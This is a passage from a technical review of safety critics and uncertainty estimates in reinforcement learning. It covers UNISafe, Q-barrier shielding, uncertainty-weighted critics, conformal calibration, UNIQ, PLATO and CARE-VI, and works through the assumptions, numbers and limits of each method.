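where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scale. With κ = 1, ε = 1 and u = 1.4, a state with an apparently safe margin of 0.5 gets −0.4 and counts as a failure. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which every action leads to something unpredictable.

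In a test where the training data never entered the forbidden area, the choice of threshold had a large effect on both kinds of error:

| Threshold | Safe states wrongly rejected | Unsafe states wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the chosen value | 15% | 4% |
| Chosen value | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 above the chosen value | 2% | 57% |

Seo and colleagues chose the disagreement threshold using held-out familiar recordings. This controls the false-alarm rate on familiar data but does not guarantee a low rate of missed dangers, which they observed only in experiments on this one task.

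In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter was run from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO, a generally conservative method | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
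| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without removing noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with a filter for known failures, but replaced five times as many actions. The version that included noise in its uncertainty estimate had about as few failures but left far more attempts unfinished. COMBO replaced more than half of all actions without reducing failures overall, so replacing actions helps only if the right ones are replaced.

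The researchers also replayed 50 recordings in which a real robot had knocked over a Jenga tower, and fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They warn that the separate prediction networks may not capture the main model's real uncertainty. The fallback policy also searches for high safety values, so it can still find an action on which those networks agree but are wrong.

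### Pessimistic cost critics

A cost critic predicts future harm, such as the number of collisions, the way an ordinary critic predicts reward. With a cost critic, the selection effect favours actions whose cost it underestimates. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this by taking the highest of four cost critics' predictions. Their shield compares that prediction with the agent's remaining budget, which is the cost it may still incur in the episode. The shield leaves an action's weight unchanged if the prediction is within the budget, and multiplies the weight by e⁻ˣ if the prediction exceeds the budget by x.

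If the remaining budget is 3 and the critics predict costs of 2, 2.5, 3 and 5 for one action, the highest prediction exceeds the budget by 2 and the action's weight falls to 0.14. If the only other action is within budget and otherwise equally likely, the agent picks the risky one about 12% of the time. In practice, the shield first multiplies the budget by 1.25 or 1.5, which offsets some of the pessimism of using the highest prediction.

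The shield works on top of a policy with fixed weights that adapts by reading the history of its earlier episodes. In three of the five test environments, the goals and obstacles moved from the centre of the map, where most had been in training, towards the edges. In a grid world with this shift, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With two simulated vehicles, the shielded policy incurred more cost than the unshielded one at first, when the agent knew least about its new surroundings, and became safer only from the second or third episode.

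The other two environments used new target speeds from the same range as in training, so they don't test OOD inputs. A four-legged robot improved on both cost and return. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, cost fell by 81%, but return also fell by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors in their learned model of the environment made the shield too cautious there. Any such effect would be indirect, since the shield doesn't use that model when choosing actions.

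They also tested the critics on the actions their agent took, which is needed because of the selection effect. A cost prediction should be at least the observed cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Using the highest of the four predictions instead of their mean raised the share of steps where this held in three environments (from 79% to 90% in the best case) but lowered it slightly in two. Taking the maximum can make a prediction fail this check because it also raises the prediction for the next state. With no discounting and a step that costs 1, mean predictions of 5 now and 4 next pass, while maximum predictions of 5.5 and 5 fail. Predictions that pass are consistent with each other but may still be wrong.

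The shield checks only eight sampled actions at a time in continuous tasks, which limits the search for errors. In the two speed tasks, larger samples tended to raise both return and cost. A larger sample is more likely to include at least one action that passes the shield, rightly or wrongly.

### Reducing over-caution

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure by raising its predictions for the current policy's actions and lowering them for recorded ones. This makes the critic less likely to miss dangers, but it can also lead the critic to predict the same high probability of failure for every action, which leaves the actor with no gradient to follow towards safer actions.

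*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies the most caution where the critic is uncertain and predicts a high cost. Like Schmitt and colleagues, it computes an uncertainty u from the critic's gradients with respect to all its weights. It then multiplies the conservative part of the loss by log(1 + u), and doubles this multiplier if the predicted cost is above average. A familiar, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a multiplier of 0.10, and an unfamiliar, high-cost one with u = 9 gets 4.6. Because the doubling depends on the critic's own prediction, an unfamiliar action whose cost the critic underestimates may get only half the caution it needs. The loss as printed also lowers the predicted cost of random actions. This may be a misprint, since caution requires raising it.

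The method then assigns costs to the most uncertain inputs by interpolating from similar inputs on which the critic has low uncertainty. This makes the predictions smoother, but a small hazard surrounded by safe states would get a safe label.

The table gives average reward, then average cost, for five of the six tasks.

| Task and cost limit | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
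|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2, 5 | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach, 5 | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The new critic earned more reward than the conservative one in four of these tasks, usually at a similar or lower cost. Its headline reduction in violations of about 40% appears to refer to CarButton1, and is measured against an agent with no safety critic. Both other safety critics had slightly lower costs than the new one on that task. The new critic's average cost was within the limit in only two of the six tasks. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between results.

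Bethell and colleagues also compared the predicted costs in CarGoal2 with the true ones. The slopes of their critic's predictions had a squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the standard critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports the claim that uniform caution distorts the slopes an actor follows. However, the conservative critic was the most accurate on the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08.

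Another approach is to vary how strongly the filter intervenes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the critic predicts the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps, and the standard deviation of that prediction can control the filter's strength. This helps only if the standard deviation is reliable on the actions the policy proposes.

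*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gathers data to correct excessive caution. It keeps the main policy cautious and adds a second policy, used only to collect experience, that favours actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. The second policy tries actions whose cost may be lower than the cautious estimate, and the results can correct the critic's estimates up or down. When the optimistic estimate is wrong, the agent commits a real safety violation during training before the critic is corrected.

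## Can reliability on novel observations be guaranteed?

Many different environments could have produced the same training data, so the data alone can't determine how wrong a critic is on an input outside that data. A guarantee for such an input needs an assumption that links the input to the data.

### Two environments with the same data

Suppose pulling the untried lever in the corridor gives a reward of 10 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and the environments are otherwise identical. Both then produce the same dataset, so any training procedure gives the same critic and the same uncertainty estimate in both.

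If the critic predicts 9 with an estimated error of 1, the error estimate is exactly right in A, but the actual error in B is 9. No prediction is closer than 5 to both 0 and 10, so any error bound below 5 fails in at least one of the two environments. A third environment, where the lever gives a reward of −1,000, also fits the data and raises the smallest safe bound to 505. Without a limit on rewards, no finite bound is safe. Another million walks to the lever would not help, because they would give the same result in all three environments.

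An estimate can work well in practice without a guarantee, because real environments aren't chosen to defeat the estimator. But guaranteeing reliability requires ruling out some environments. *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2012) explicitly considers only environments that match the recorded transitions and satisfy given smoothness limits, and seeks the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return across all of them.

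### Assumptions and their costs

**Bounded rewards** limit the value of every observation, as with the 0 to 100 range that sets the initial uncertainty in Wasserstein Actor-Critic. But the limit is the same for every unseen input, so an explorer has to try them all and a cautious agent has to avoid them all. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this limit with one that also assumes a maximum difference between related tasks. With a smaller assumed maximum, the new limit was more often the tighter of the two, and the agent learned faster. But if tasks can differ by more than the assumed maximum, the new limit may be wrong.

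**Smoothness** assumptions put limits on the true value that widen with distance from the data. Suppose the value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the agent knows that actions 2 and 4 are worth 4 and 5. Action 3 must then be worth between 3 and 6, while action 10 could be worth anything from −7 to 17. The data can show that an assumed maximum slope is too small but not that it is large enough, because a lever or a cliff edge can change the value abruptly between two recorded points. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits overestimation even when the critic generalises badly outside the dataset, but the proof assumes that both the learned Q-function and the environment's transitions are smooth, and a designer can constrain only the Q-function.

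A **known kernel** describes in more detail how values at different inputs are related, but the designer still has to choose its lengthscale. The infinite-width theorem for UVU doesn't avoid this problem, since it only shows that UVU's uncertainty estimates match an ensemble's, and both could still differ from the critic's error.

**Coverage** requires the data to include the states and actions that the best policy uses. The data may omit bad actions if the agent values them pessimistically enough. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) summarises a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues in which a pessimistic offline agent's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the dataset. The guarantee depends on the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy uses a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 10% of its steps on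 a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the largest ratio is at least 100. If the pair never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the result gives no bound on the shortfall.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the outcome depends on the input. It instead requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

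1. Train a predictor on part of the data.
2. Measure its errors on n held-out calibration examples.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here δ is the acceptable failure rate.
4. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This holds for any predictor, although an inaccurate one produces wide intervals.

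A 90% coverage guarantee holds on average over inputs. If novel inputs make up 5% of the examples, the interval can miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. If it does miss them all, and novel inputs make up half of the cases after deployment, coverage is at most 50%.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested prediction intervals on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits, intervals designed for 90% coverage contained 90.2% of ordinary test outcomes. When the researchers resampled the test set to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, even though all the test examples came from the original recordings.

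### What reweighting requires

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each calibration error the weight

w(x) = probability of x after the shift / probability of x in the calibration data

and using the weights to calculate the threshold. With the true weights, average coverage in their experiment rose to 90.8%. The calculation also includes the new input, as if its error were infinite. Suppose 99 calibration examples have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 20. The new input then has 20/119, or about 17%, of the total weight. A 90% interval must be infinite in this case, because the finite errors account for only 83%.

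Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. If 90 calibration examples have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 10, a common formula gives an effective sample size of about 12. Coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes. The weights can be learned from unlabelled inputs collected after the shift, but errors in the weights weaken the guarantee.

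Reweighting can help a critic only under two further conditions. Every possible new input must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, which excludes entirely new kinds of observation. The outcomes for a given input must also have the same distribution as before (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A worn motor violates this second condition because the same position and action now lead to a different outcome.

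An agent also changes its own inputs, because its policy depends on the training data and determines which states come next. Standard reweighting assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes extensions for this kind of feedback, which need to account for how the data influenced the choice of inputs.

### UNIQ

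UNIQ applies conformal calibration to offline reinforcement learning. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns the value of a state from recorded actions only. A setting τ determines how optimistic that value is. At τ = 0.5 it is the average over the recorded actions, and higher settings move it towards the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ in every state, while UNIQ lowers it in states where three value networks disagree.

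Upadhyay holds out 20% of the recorded steps and computes the TD error of the networks' average prediction V on each of them:

α = |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

The conformal threshold q is the value that 90% of these errors don't exceed. UNIQ then divides the standard deviation of the networks' predictions by q to get a score u, and sets

τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + exp(5(u(s) − 1)))

With q = 2 and τ between 0.5 and 0.9, a disagreement of 1 gives τ = 0.87 and a disagreement of 4 gives τ = 0.50.

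The conformal guarantee applies to the TD errors, not to the disagreement. For example, if the three networks predict 7, 10 and 13 in every state, every reward is 1, and γ is 0.9, then the average prediction of 10 has a TD error of zero (1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10) even though the networks disagree everywhere. If the networks instead agree on a wrong value in a novel state, u is zero and UNIQ is at its most optimistic. One of the paper's propositions states that u exceeds 1 in at most a fraction δ of familiar states, but the proof assumes a link between disagreement and TD error that need not exist. Elsewhere, Upadhyay more accurately describes q as a "global rescaling" and not a guarantee for each state, and rescaling every disagreement equally can't improve the detection of novel states.

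A small TD error doesn't guarantee an accurate value either, since a critic that predicts 0 throughout the corridor fits every recorded step. The guarantee also applies only to the networks as they were at calibration, so UNIQ recomputes q every 5,000 training steps.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine walking, running and hopping datasets, with three runs on each, compared with 81.6 for IQL. It is less clear how much the calibration contributed. On one hopping dataset, full UNIQ scored 59.3 and a version without calibration scored 16.1, but the two versions also differed in how they penalized disagreement. The full version had no separate penalty, while the other subtracted one standard deviation from the values in its targets. When both used that penalty, UNIQ scored 13.7 with calibration and 16.1 without. Over four datasets, calibration raised the average from 45.2 to 48.0, with a single run per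 setting.

### A guaranteed detection rate

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) use conformal calibration to detect novel steps. They train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and record the reconstruction errors in the training environment. The detector flags a new step if all five errors are at or above a threshold below which a fraction δ of the recorded errors lie. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

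The calibration set contains only familiar steps, so it can't establish how often the detector catches novel ones. With δ = 0.05 and one autoencoder, the threshold is near the bottom of the range of ordinary errors, and the detector flags about 95% of familiar steps. It catches at least the same share of novel steps only if their errors tend to be at least as large as those on familiar steps. That extra assumption is plausible, but it could fail because each autoencoder receives the next state as input, and one that has learned to copy well could reconstruct a novel state accurately.

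Requiring all five autoencoders to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, as Prashant and colleagues intend, but it also lowers the detection rate. If each one exceeds the threshold on 95% of novel steps, all five might do so on only 75%. The usual conformal approach would set the threshold near the top of the range of errors on familiar steps. This limits false alarms to about 5% on steps exchangeable with the familiar ones, but it does not guarantee how many novel steps the detector catches.

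In tests with changed physics and disturbed actions, the detector's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 in four environments, higher than the dynamics-model detector PEDM's in each. These scores show that the detector provides useful information about novelty, but they don't show whether it achieves the claimed detection rate, which depends on the threshold.

### Can disagreement disappear during training?

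*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that disagreement between models can't vanish under a certain condition. Its method, PLATO, learns from recordings of related tasks, such as running at different speeds, and represents each task by a list of numbers called a code. It creates unfamiliar codes by moving the existing ones away from the centre of the training tasks. Ten learned models then predict what would happen under the new codes, and the policy learns less from steps on which the models disagree.

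Let S₀ be the disagreement on some input at one point in training, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose that moving a model's weights by a distance d changes its prediction by at most L·d. If D is the root mean square, over the models, of the total distance their weights travel afterwards, the disagreement S at any later time satisfies

S ≥ S₀ − L·D

With S₀ = 3, L = 2 and D = 1, the disagreement stays at 1 or above. With D = 2, the lower bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem assumes that S₀ is greater than L·D.

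This inequality doesn't distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones. Jeong and colleagues argue that the assumption can hold on novel inputs because training isn't designed to reduce disagreement there. This explains why disagreement might survive in practice, but it doesn't explain why S₀ would be greater than L·D, because D counts all movement, whatever its direction. Two steps that cancel each other still add to D, and random variation between batches can keep the weights moving late in training. Starting the calculation later makes D smaller, but the disagreement may already have collapsed by then. Even if the assumption holds, the remaining disagreement may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't relate it to the models' errors.

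Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theorem's conclusion in experiments but did not derive its main assumption. The variance among the models' predictions was 13 times as high on unfamiliar tasks as on training tasks for a hopping robot with changed ground friction, and four times as high for a robot with new target speeds. In a separate check on the hopping robot, the ratio averaged 27.8 over three runs at the end of training. The corresponding ratios of standard deviations are about 3.6, 2 and 5.3.

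Across 30 tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk in different directions, disagreement also had a rank correlation of 0.55 with how far a simpler agent fell short of an expert. The distance of a task's code from the centre had a correlation of −0.02. This is good evidence that disagreement can be informative on unfamiliar tasks, but the models predict the next state and reward, so their disagreement measures local uncertainty, not a critic's uncertainty.

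In another test, the signal missed unfamiliar goals. Jeong and colleagues trained the four-legged robot on goals far from its starting point and held out the nearer ones. Disagreement rose as the codes moved outwards but stayed flat as they moved inwards, towards the held-out goals. The researchers conclude that domain knowledge has to rule out such cases, because the training data don't reveal them.

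### Assuming that the critic's error is calibrated

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes assumptions directly about the critic's error. Its method improves TD targets by considering several next actions. It ranks the actions by the mean prediction of two critics minus a multiple of their disagreement, and keeps more candidates when the scores are too close to separate. A third critic helps choose among the candidates and checks the chosen action's value, which the method caps at the first two critics' mean.

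For each action, Zou and colleagues assume that random variation in the score is no greater than that of a normal distribution with variance

d²/4 + ε²

where d is the difference between the two critics' predictions and ε is a fixed floor of 0.05. The floor matters when the critics agree, since they may share an error. With ten candidates and a 10% failure probability, two critics that agree exactly on every action need a gap of about 0.33 between scores before the method narrows its choice. If they differ by 1 on every action, the gap must be about 3.3.

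The resulting theorem limits how far a score gap can be from its average over the randomness of training, but not how far that average can be from the truth. If training consistently makes both critics overrate a novel action by 20, the average score is also too high and the theorem still holds.

Another theorem limits how much the chosen action's value can be overestimated, but it assumes a limit on each critic's bias. If that assumed limit is 20 for all three critics, the theorem's limit on the overestimate is at least 20. The theorem is useful only if someone already knows a small limit on the bias for that action, and an uncertainty estimate was supposed to provide that limit.

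Zou and colleagues require a check of the floor on independent held-out data. Their reported check uses artificial normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging two critics reduces this to about 0.035, which is below the floor, and the setup passed all 12 checks of extreme errors and all 260 checks of the assumed inequality. This supports the calculation for the chosen noise, but it doesn't test trained critics on novel observations. The scale may also be unrealistic. A running robot that earns a reward of 16,000 in 1,000 steps has values of around 1,600 when γ = 0.99, so a floor of 0.05 is about 0.003% of the value.

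A second artificial experiment shows why it matters that critics make different errors. When one critic both chose an action and supplied its value, overestimation accumulated over 120 steps. Using a separate critic for the value kept the bias near zero, but Zou and colleagues had placed that critic's main error at a different action. If both critics had overrated the same action, its value would still have been overestimated.

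CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three learning algorithms and four simulated robots, with three runs each. These results support using it to build training targets, but they don't show that its assumptions hold on novel inputs. Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data couldn't show that either.
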